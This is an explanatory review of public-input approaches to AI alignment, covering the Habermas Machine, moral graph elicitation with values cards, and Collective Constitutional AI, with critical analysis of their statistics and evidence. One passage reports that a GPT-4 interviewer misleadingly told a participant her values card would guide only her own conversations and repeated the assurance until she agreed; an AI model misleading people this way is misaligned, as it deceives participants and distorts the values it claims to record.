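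Because about forty groups in the assembly discussed each question, researchers could also test whether different groups united around the same answer. In the earlier experiments, every group had a different question, so researchers could tell only whether groups became more united. In exploratory analyses, Tessler and colleagues found that opinion across the assembly had shifted on five of the nine questions. News events are an unlikely cause, since participants gave both ratings in the same session.

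A shift of this kind could have a purely arithmetical cause. Suppose 60 percent of the country favours a proposal. If groups of five form at random, about 68 percent of them will have a majority in favour. If one dissenter in every divided group then joins the local majority, support across the assembly rises to 66 percent without anyone offering a new argument, because more of the groups had a majority in favour to begin with.

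But the measured convergence was much weaker than one dissenter per group changing sides. It averaged one net change in five discussions, and at that rate the same mechanism would raise support by little more than one percentage point, or about three points if 80 percent had favoured the proposal at the start. Such small shifts would be very hard to detect among 200 people. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless found shifts on five questions, which suggests that something moved many separate groups in the same direction. The cause might have been a good argument that came up in group after group, or it might equally have been a slant in the model, since the same system wrote the statements for all of them.

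The analyses were exploratory, which calls for some caution. If the researchers tested each question at the usual 5 percent level, nine tests would produce at least one false positive less than half the time, so chance is a poor explanation for five shifts. The larger risk is that researchers can choose how to measure a shift after seeing the data. Running another assembly and announcing the expected shifts beforehand could remove this risk.

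Opinions that were already firm moved less. When Tessler and Bakker presented the study in February 2025, a political scientist in the audience asked how the method compares with ordinary deliberation on polarized topics such as Brexit. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler answered that the shifts in opinion were small but significant, and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected. One would hope for roughly this pattern from a reflection procedure that can't supply new facts, because people have heard the arguments about Europe for years and a short summary of five opinions is unlikely to contain a new one. But a mild social influence that works only on people who don't much care would produce the same pattern.

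### Reanalyses and related experiments

DeepMind published the questions and data, so other researchers can check the results. But nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the human-mediator or the opinion-exposure experiment. Follow-up work so far consists of a reanalysis that shares an author with the original study, a few reuses of the data for other purposes, and experiments on different systems.

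The reanalysis by Dong and colleagues, who include Bakker, addresses the suspicion that people accept group statements because the wording is vague enough for each side to read its own view into it. For example, if Amira and Dev both endorse "as long as other patients can rest", they may still disagree about whether a son can bring two small children at three in the morning.

Their measure of ambiguity builds on examples like this. A language model first generates 60 test cases for a topic. Another model then plays 30 people with different interests and judges whether each group statement permits or prohibits each case. If x is the average judgement, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the statement's disagreement score on that case is

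d = 4x(1 − x)

The score is 1 when the simulated raters split evenly, 0.36 when nine in ten agree, and 0 when all agree. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all cases.

The team applied this to 612 winning statements from the virtual assembly. They dropped the question about the internet, since an answer to it doesn't permit or prohibit anything, and kept only the rounds that had begun with at least one person on each side. Vague wording seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more were neutral or agreed only slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed, though it should have fallen if ambiguity hid disagreement.

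The team also found no support for the suspicion on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. In four public conversations there, ambiguous statements were no more likely to win support from both of the main opinion groups, and in one conversation on energy policy they seemed to do slightly worse.

These results are only moderate evidence against the crudest account of how the Habermas Machine reaches agreement. The raters were simulated, and the team compared them with real people in only one domain, a set of 20 university speech policies, where the two ambiguity rankings correlated at 0.48. The analysis is also observational, and every statement in it had already won an election for broad appeal, which may have removed the most and least ambiguous drafts. The ratings also measure how much people agreed with the statement, whereas the group agreement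 index measures their positions on the original question.

Of the 307 rounds that Dong and colleagues could use in their reanalysis, only 203 began with members on opposite sides; the other third had no open disagreement to resolve. If the other cohorts were similar, and if groups without opposed members stayed about where they were, then an average rise of 8 points in the index would mean a rise of about 12 among groups that began divided. That is still less than one change of side for every three discussions.

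*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also uses the assembly data, but to test methods for choosing a representative set of opinions. It does not test DeepMind's claims about mediation.

Experiments in which a language model joins a live group discussion as a facilitator come closer to a second test of convergence, although the task is different. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing with a candidate choice than groups without one, and their odds of ending in complete consensus were between four and five times as high. If 20 percent of unassisted groups reached consensus, odds about four times as high would mean that roughly half of assisted groups did, but the estimates are imprecise, and the share could be anywhere from under a third to nearly three-quarters. The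 unassisted groups could also talk freely, so the increase in agreement did not come just from discussing something rather than reading about it.

But participants don't always notice a benefit. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money among charities. Some groups had a model that summarized the discussion, some had one that followed a set of facilitation principles, and some had no facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with a facilitator and 4.5 without one, a difference too small to mean much given how widely the answers varied.

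## Values cards and the moral graph

The Habermas Machine works from people's opinions, whereas moral graph elicitation uses interviews about the values behind those opinions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use participants' judgements of which values are wiser to build a moral graph, a network whose arrows point from less wise values to wiser ones. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, wants to train AI systems on such graphs.

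### Values as ways of choosing

People asked about their values usually answer with a rule, a slogan or an abstract word such as "freedom". Klingefjord and colleagues use a narrower definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for the closeness you want. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because closeness matters to you beyond this one choice. In Taylor's account, people use their values as a language for comparing options, describing one as noble and another as drab.

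Tying the definition to attention makes it usable in an interview. Research on how people search through options treats a choice as a series of small acceptances and rejections, so what a person looks for while choosing reveals their criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues record each criterion as an attention policy, which is one line naming something the person looks for because it matters in itself. A value is a set of these policies that someone uses together in one kind of situation. A values card lists the policies under a title and a short summary.

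In one of the study's questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. A participant might prefer that the chatbot recommend a particular outcome, or might offer a rule, such as following the word of a religious leader. The value behind that rule might be to seek out more experienced people in her life who could help her gain perspective. Someone who rejects the rule could still share that value.

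Another question came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the resulting card, "Igniting Curiosity", the chatbot's role is to awaken curiosity in the user and help the user awaken it in others. The table below lists the card's three attention policies on the left and invented examples on the right.

| Attention policy | What the chatbot might notice |
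|---|---|
| MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest | The parent writes at length about a game the boy is building |
| SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user | The parent asks why the game holds his attention |
| OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions | The parent used to enjoy programming and could help with the game |

A principle such as "support freedom" gives the chatbot much less guidance. It could justify leaving the boy at his computer or leaving the parent free to take it away. A reader could check whether the chatbot showed interest in what the boy enjoys, but they would have to decide whose freedom counts before they could check whether its answer supported freedom.

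The format also separates values that share a name. For honesty, the study has one card about looking for gaps in the evidence behind a claim, another about looking for ways a listener could misread one's words, and a third about noticing a bodily sense of whether one means what one is saying.

Not every card meets the standard. "Inspiring Discipline", also from the homework question, includes "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline", which are surely a means to something else. A chatbot also cannot see anyone's eyes light up, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

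Their account of how values improve also comes from philosophy. Taylor describes a change as an "epistemic gain" when the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes more comprehensive values, which tell a person, for example, when to put honesty before tact and when not to. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas by proposing that a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. On this account, people can make moral progress without first settling on an ultimate theory of right and wrong.

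"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" rejects voting on values or averaging them, because both would lose the knowledge of which value suits which situation and favour the middle of the range over the people who have learned most. The paper adds that, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, a moral graph would record what people care about now and the improvements they recognise, one step at a time and in a form that anyone can inspect.

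### From an opinion to an arrow

The procedure begins with a question that a chatbot might receive. Participants in the trial chose among the abortion question, the homework question and a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6, 2021. They wrote how they thought ChatGPT should respond. An interviewer built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then tried to find the value behind the answer. It could ask about similar choices the participant had made, what a rule was meant to protect, a time when they had lived by the value, or a person they admired for it.

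In the interview that the paper prints in full, a participant answered the abortion question by writing that life is sacred to God and that abortion is murder. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because she was thinking mainly of herself. She remembered how scared she had been. She said she now thinks about how other people would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance.

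From this the model drafted a card called "Religious Adherence". According to the card, ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. It should attend to situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not keeping to them. The participant had mentioned other people's feelings, which the card omits, but not loyalty or blessing.

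She approved of the card for Christians but said she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The interviewer told her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was misleading because the project aimed to produce a single model for everyone. She refused again, and when the interviewer repeated the assurance, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, but the card does not include her condition.

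Next, the system merges duplicates. It compares the attention policies of each new card with those of existing cards, and a language model decides whether two cards describe the same value. If they do, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Some people therefore approve a card that the model wrote for someone else.

A language model then looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other. For the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", the model first identified achievement and personal growth as what both values were really about. It then explained what the move had clarified, that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone, and rewrote the old attention policies to match. In the finished story, the narrator used to push through strict routines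 and often felt exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

The system picks three stories close to each participant's own concerns. The participant reads them and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in each story became wiser. If most voters say yes, an arrow joins the two cards in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first account of the trial, adds that the team kept only arrows whose direction few people disagreed about.

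Some changes in values are not improvements in this sense. Participants agreed that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is the problem, but they did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. A parent who moves from one to the other has started to care about something different, rather than found a better way to care about the same thing.

### Scoring the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values in each context using PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. It models a reader who starts at a random card and follows the arrows towards wiser ones. At each step the reader follows an arrow with a probability of 85 percent and otherwise jumps to a random card. The reader is equally likely to take any of a card's outgoing arrows, and always jumps from a card that has none. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends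 on it in the long run. The paper does not give its own probability, so 85 percent is the usual PageRank setting.

Suppose the hospital group from earlier produces four cards for the context "when a patient is dying". "Same Rules" attends to whether every family gets equal treatment, "Quiet Ward" to whether other patients can sleep, and "Family at the Bedside" to whether relatives can be present. "The Patient's Wishes", Ewa's card, attends to whom the patient wants to see. Voters approve three moves: from Same Rules to Family at the Bedside, from Quiet Ward to Family at the Bedside, and from Family at the Bedside to The Patient's Wishes. If b is the score that every card receives from random jumps, the scores are:

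| Card | Incoming arrows | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Rules | 0 | b | 12.5% |
| Quiet Ward | 0 | b | 12.5% |
| Family at the Bedside | 2 | b + 0.85 × (b + b) = 2.7b | 33.8% |
| The Patient's Wishes | 1 | b + 0.85 × 2.7b = 3.295b | 41.2% |

The four scores add up to 7.995b, which must equal 100 percent, so b is about 12.5 percent. Family at the Bedside would win a simple count of arrows, but Ewa's card wins under PageRank because it improves on the card that had improved on the others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. A single participant's card can reach the top of the moral graph, whereas in the Habermas Machine Ewa's view could disappear because no draft included it.

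However, a single arrow can change the scores a great deal. If voters had rejected the last move, Ewa's card would have fallen to 17.5 percent and Family at the Bedside would have led with 47.4 percent. In the trial, 500 people judging three stories each could cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 per arrow in the final graph. The scoring also assumes that people who think C wiser than B and D wiser than C would think D wiser than B. The paper's evidence supports this for one step, and its authors say that longer chains need more research.

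### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. 95 percent felt that their card after merging represented them well. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats arrived at slightly different values in the interviews but often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. For example, participants agreed that it is wiser for a chatbot to help someone who is confused about abortion engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also thought it wiser to help people examine different viewpoints critically than to give them a list. The scoring gave no bonus for agreement across parties. Disagreement among voters about an arrow's direction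 led the team to remove only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes to consider.

The two sides agreed about how a chatbot should give advice, and the institute notes that they still disagreed about abortion itself. Opponents on that question can easily agree that a good adviser listens and doesn't lecture, so the participant who called abortion murder could vote for every winning card without changing her mind about abortion.

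The interview also filters out much of what divides people. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as an ideological slogan with a more personal value behind it, and argue that many conflicts of value are illusions that such slogans create. They are probably right in some cases, but this participant seems to have meant the sentence literally, as a claim about what people owe an unborn child. A method that sets such claims aside will find more agreement in what remains. The method gives no recommendation when a real conflict remains, which happened about 4 percent of the time.

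Klingefjord and colleagues think any target for aligning AI should be fine-grained, generalizable, scalable, robust, legitimate and auditable, and they judge the graph by these six criteria. The tests of these criteria vary a lot in strength.

A fine-grained target gives clear guidance in a specific situation. To illustrate this, one of the authors played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 answered using cards retrieved from the graph. The cards that guided each answer were easy to identify, whereas the general principles used by another chatbot, Claude 2.1, could have applied almost anywhere. One conversation with an author can't show how the cards would perform for ordinary users.

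To test whether values carry over to new situations, participants were shown cards from all three scenarios and asked to select those that would be wise to apply in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 percent. The authors conclude that the cards generalize, but the result fits awkwardly with their claim that values are highly contextual. If a card from a question about rioters' weapons suits an abortion question just as well, it may be broad enough to suit anything. The result doesn't firmly support either reading, because the system had already picked the cards closest to each participant's own value, which would have removed most of the irrelevant ones.

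To be scalable, the graph should produce wiser values as more people participate, and expertise should rise to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. A language model identified 60 interviews in which the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of the interviews, or about 13. As more votes came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. PageRank had no information about who had written which card.

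The paper traces in detail the rise of only one value, informed autonomy, and most of the experienced women had described something else. Informed autonomy may also appeal to many people without their experience. To separate the effect of experience from general appeal, one would have to compare how all 20 of the women's values fared with how equally common values from other participants did.

A robust target is hard for outsiders to manipulate. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each person's opening message was. The ratings did not correlate with how well people thought their values cards expressed what they cared about. This result does not show that an organised campaign would fail, and the researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants. They argue that a value is hard to fake because only someone who has lived by it knows what to attend to.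 But the interviewer supplies much of that detail, as it did with loyalty and blessing.

Legitimacy means that the people affected recognise and endorse the values. The authors compared their participants' survey answers with those of two groups of 300 who had used Polis, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question. About 89 percent of its participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The case for the last criterion, that people can audit the target, rests mainly on the design, which lets anyone trace a winning value back to the interviews and votes behind it.

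### Whether the arrows record moral learning

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as a map of moral learning. They define one value as wiser than another for a person who has learned to choose by the first and no longer needs the second. The voters had not gone through this change. They read about an invented person and judged whether that person had become wiser, which they could do without any moral learning of their own.

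A language model also wrote much of what the voters judged, drafting the cards, choosing which pairs to connect, and writing each story to suggest a gain in wisdom. The graph connects less than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 cards.

The astronomy story shows how much the way a story is told can affect which value seems better. Discipline leaves the narrator exhausted, and curiosity brings hours of happy research. A model could just as easily write about someone who took up every new interest, finished nothing, and finally mastered one subject by keeping to a daily routine. The story also has little to do with the parent's question, which was about a boy who already spent all his time on something that interested him.

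Researchers could test for this by writing equally good stories in both directions and showing them to different voters. The arrow would reflect a judgement about the values if most people favoured curiosity whichever story they read, but the storytelling if each group approved of the move it had read about. The paper reports no such comparison. The Meaning Alignment Institute had itself raised a similar concern in 2023. It suggested that a superintelligent AI might one day add arrows for people to check, but wrote that this would work only if the AI could not produce good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary changes of value. The trial did not establish that this condition holds even for GPT-4.

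"Wiser" may also have meant little more than "more agreeable" to many voters. In the published examples, voters chose curiosity over discipline and critical thinking over a list of viewpoints, and "Faith-anchored personal growth" won in the part of the graph that contains "Religious Adherence". The winners are gentle and open-ended, and few people would object to them. On Taylor's account, though, a real improvement must preserve what mattered in the earlier value. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" cared about obeying God's commandments. Under the winning card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The participant might well call that a loss, since a person's conscience can conflict with a commandment.

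Klingefjord and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They accept that the stories expose the method to the model's biases, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway voters. In future they hope to use real accounts from participants' interviews of how their values changed. That would remove the invented narrators, although someone would still have to select the accounts and perhaps edit them.

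They also defend the stories as a way of giving people reasons before they vote, as deliberative democracy tries to do. In the survey, 70.3 percent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and according to the institute's earlier report, 71 percent found that the process clarified their thinking. These answers are more relevant to reflection than whether people liked the process, but they are only participants' impressions immediately afterwards. The study did not check whether anyone later chose differently.

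Another reply is that the votes formed a coherent graph with only one small cycle, a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. Random voting would probably have produced more. But people who ranked cards by how pleasant they sounded would produce no cycles, so the graph's coherence doesn't show that people chose the wiser cards rather than the more pleasant ones. The graph also has few arrows for its size, so cycles had few chances to form.

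The paper's most direct evidence concerns people whose own value ranked lower. An appendix states that in 89 percent of cases these people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, which would come close to showing that they had learned something. According to the main text, however, they were asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and someone can accept a ranking as fair without agreeing with it. The graph's arrows are therefore better evidence of which changes of value people find plausible when a model explains them well than of any change in the voters.

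### From training a model to full-stack alignment

The Meaning Alignment Institute introduced democratic fine-tuning in August 2023. The aim was to gather a moral graph from the public and train a language model on it. OpenAI funded the trial. The 2024 paper describes how the training could work. For each question, the system would identify the context and retrieve the highest-ranking values card from the graph. People or another model would then rate possible answers by how well they followed that card, and the trained model would learn from the ratings. In the Ritalin conversation, GPT-4 had the cards in its instructions but received no further training.

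The authors said in 2024 that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of projects describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", which suggests that a model would generate the values. In *Wise AI*, a page seeking donations, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within about six months. His final report on the page says only that the funding had come from other sources, and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

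In 2024 the institute released WiseLLama-8B, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model trained on synthetic conversations. To create the training data, a language model was given a series of prompts to identify attention policies that suited each user's situation. WiseLLama-8B learned to label parts of its answers with the policies behind them. It therefore uses the format of the values cards, but there is no sign that its training data drew on the moral graph built with 500 Americans. The model's page has no evaluation results and says there is no accompanying paper.

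No one appears to have released a model trained on the public's moral graph, so it is unknown whether training on the graph would improve a chatbot's advice or whether the graph's contributors would like the results. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some participants disagreed with.

In July 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a broader programme to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. For example, a person may go online for friendship, but a recommender system records only clicks and the company that runs it counts daily users, so neither measure captures friendship. Training one wise model would not fix this if the company still earned more by keeping people scrolling.

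*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory. Its co-authors include Bakker and Tessler, who worked on the Habermas Machine. The paper calls for "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate values from impulses, addictions and slogans and record how values justify one another. It uses moral graph elicitation as a case study and suggests that the graph might also guide AI representatives that negotiate for a population faster than its members could vote. Another proposal is for market intermediaries, AI agents that would pay companies according to how much their customers flourish, as judged by the customers' own values.

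The new programme still lacks the evidence that was missing from the old one. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical", and list as open questions whether moral graph elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations and how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. They also criticise systems that collect values as free text, because after a long conversation it is hard to separate what users believe from suggestions they accepted. The attention-policy format has the same problem, since a participant can accept a suggested attention policy as easily as a suggested slogan, especially when the interviewer keeps asking until she says yes.

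The Meaning Alignment Institute has also changed its view of written principles. In 2023 it argued that a constitution could never contain enough moral detail to guide a model. In February 2026, its *Model Integrity and Character* praised Anthropic's long new constitution for describing a character for the model rather than relying on a list of rules, as OpenAI's equivalent does.

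## Turning public votes into training principles

In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. They turned the most widely supported answers into a constitution and trained a model on it, a step the moral graph trial did not take. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say this was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

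In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model guided by written principles makes many of the judgements that people usually make when training a chatbot. The chatbot first answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticizes each answer against one principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the chatbot produces pairs of answers, and a model picks whichever better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers train a reward model on these choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People still supply the comparisons that teach it to be helpful. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the method helps public debate because anyone can read a constitution and argue about it, whereas the separate choices of hired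 raters are opaque.

### Who took part and what they voted on

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the last month and had read news articles about it in the last four months. The organizers added this filter because pilots without it attracted spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product neither read about it nor discuss it with friends or family, so the sample probably leaned towards people already interested in AI.

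Participants voted on Polis, marking each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could also add their own statements, but the organizers changed the platform to require 30 votes first. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. In the instructions, the organizers promised that the rules would directly guide a chatbot at a leading AI lab, but gave no examples of how a chatbot behaves under different rules.

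The organizers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first voters would have something to vote on. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds ranged from "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" to deliberately controversial statements about free speech and historical injustice, and the organizers adapted seven of them from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, because voters eventually had 275 statements to choose from.

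Comparing the seeds with the finished constitution gives some reason to doubt this. At least nine of the 21 seeds survive in recognizable wording, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. For example, the public constitution's principle against "torture, slavery, or cruelty" began as a seed. Participants approved these statements by wide margins and presumably meant it, but the organizers supplied the ideas, and nobody knows whether participants would have raised them themselves.

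Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and about a quarter remained after moderation. Following criteria set in advance, the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything too badly phrased to understand. They also removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". When possible, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them.

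### Consensus across two opinion groups

Polis sorts people by how they vote. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes differ most, to place each person on a two-dimensional map where people with similar votes are close together. A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, although the paper gives the number of participants as 1,002.)

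The organizers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree. For groups A and B,

consensus = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. In a hypothetical vote, 93 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B agree that the AI should tell the truth. This statement scores 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.84 and passes. In the same vote, 80 percent of group A but only 30 percent of group B want the AI to put the common good above individual rights. That statement scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 and fails, even though 62 percent of all participants support it.

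The second statement and its opposite, which put individual liberty above collective welfare, were both seed statements. Both failed in the real vote because the groups did not agree on them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than an ordinary majority, because a statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85 percent in each, and a "pass" counts the same as a "disagree". But it protects only the groups that the clustering finds. Suppose one participant in twenty relies on a screen reader and all of them reject a statement. If they are spread evenly across both groups, their votes lower each group's support by no more than five points, and a popular statement still passes. A minority within a group can also be outvoted, since a statement that everyone in A supports needs only 73 percent of B.

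The organizers set the cut-off by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they too contained 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and thought a text of similar length and density was less likely to cause problems in training. The number of public ideas included therefore depended on the length of the company's document, not on any view about how much agreement is enough.

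Many statements also scored close to the cut-off. The median score was 0.70, so small changes in score could have changed whether many of them passed. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With that many votes, a score near the cut-off has a standard error of roughly 0.05 from chance alone. A statement that scored 0.70 could easily have passed with a different thousand Americans, and one that scored 0.75 could have failed.

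Agreement was high overall. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a statement. The median was 0.25, which would be a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody had passed. They take this as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. But many of the statements were ones that hardly anyone opposes, such as that an AI should be friendly or should not bully people. Huang and colleagues also note that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

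### From statements to instructions

Three people independently looked for statements that expressed the same idea, merged them, and settled their differences by discussion. The organizers then reworded each result as an instruction for choosing between two answers. These are three examples:

| What participants wrote | Edited statement | "Choose the response that is …" |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should be easily understandable"; "The ai should give clear and concise answers" | The AI should be easily understandable and give clear and concise answers | "most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers" |
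| "AI should never control humans"; "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans"; "AI should not rule human" | The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "Never sexually harass" | The AI should never sexually harass users | "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |

The first example loses nothing important. In the second, participants had set an absolute limit on what an AI may do or even want, but the instruction is only to choose whichever of two answers is less likely to cross it. The third began as a rule about what the AI does and became a rule about how users perceive its behavior. An answer that harasses someone who doesn't recognize the harassment would break the participant's rule but might not break the edited one. The organizers tried to change as little as possible, and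 part of the problem is the format, because a comparison between two answers can't express an absolute prohibition.

The merging also affected how much each idea counted in training. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, so it repeatedly steers the model towards harmlessness. The organizers didn't want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it independently, and they gave no principle extra weight for its popularity. If training draws on all 75 principles equally, each guides about one comparison in 75, so "Choose the response that is least scary" has the same weight as the principle against threatening humanity.

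Some repetition remained in the public constitution, which asks for the response that is "as truthful as possible" and, separately, for one that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Truthfulness therefore counted at least twice, which may be right, but nobody had voted on how much weight it should have.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both the public's constitution and the company's, and estimates that about half of their concepts and values overlap. The public's version places more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Its principles also tend to promote good behaviour, whereas the company's are more often about avoiding bad behaviour. Only the company's version has principles about avoiding medical advice or being suitable for children.

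The two lists were not independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence that the company and the public agree. For example, one of the shared principles Anthropic cites, on the human rights to freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, was a seed statement adapted from the company's own text.

Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. The organizers offered a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but none of the 75 public principles mentions them. One does ask for acceptance of people of different races and religions. A sample of Americans may not give much weight to non-Western perspectives, but people elsewhere, who had no vote, would use the same chatbot.

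### What the trained models did

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seed. Differences between the two models should therefore come from the constitutions. The results on capability, helpfulness and harmlessness were:

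| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

To produce the Elo scores, people talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 percent of the time. The standard model's lead on harmlessness was barely statistically significant. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but according to its text, a higher score is better. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo on the experiment, calls the models equally helpful and harmless, which is fair given such small differences.

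The similarity in harmlessness may be weak evidence about the public's principles in particular. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, cites earlier work in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity was enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant. If so, almost any sensible constitution might have produced a similarly harmless model.

To measure political opinions, the researchers used OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Neither constitution made the model lean more liberal or conservative than the other did. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, even though its constitution came from a representative sample. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give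 an opinion, as its principles about impartiality would encourage. People may want a chatbot to stay out of politics even if they don't do so themselves, so this result isn't necessarily a failure.

The most striking result was that the public model showed less social bias than the standard model on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a test that includes questions the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer. For instance, the text might describe a man of 70 and a man of 25 who both applied for a job, and the model is asked which of them struggled with the computer. A model that picks the older man is relying on a stereotype. The public model was also less biased on six of the nine dimensions than Claude Instant 1.2, a product Anthropic had already released, although that comparison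 was not controlled.

Anthropic and CIP both present the BBQ result as a success, and for the model it was one, but it does not show that the participants had reflected. BBQ tests the model, and nobody measured whether the participants knew more or reasoned better after voting. One person could quickly write down the principles that might explain the result, such as being "most fair and impartial", without any deliberation, and a model trained on that person's list might score just as well.

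The lower scores may have the same cause as the political result, since a model that often declines to take sides will do well on questions where the right answer is "can't tell". To attribute the improvement to the public process, researchers would have to train models on other lists, such as one made from the first statements people submitted or one that a single employee wrote quickly to favour impartiality. They would also need several training runs for each list, because a single pair of models cannot show how much scores vary by chance.

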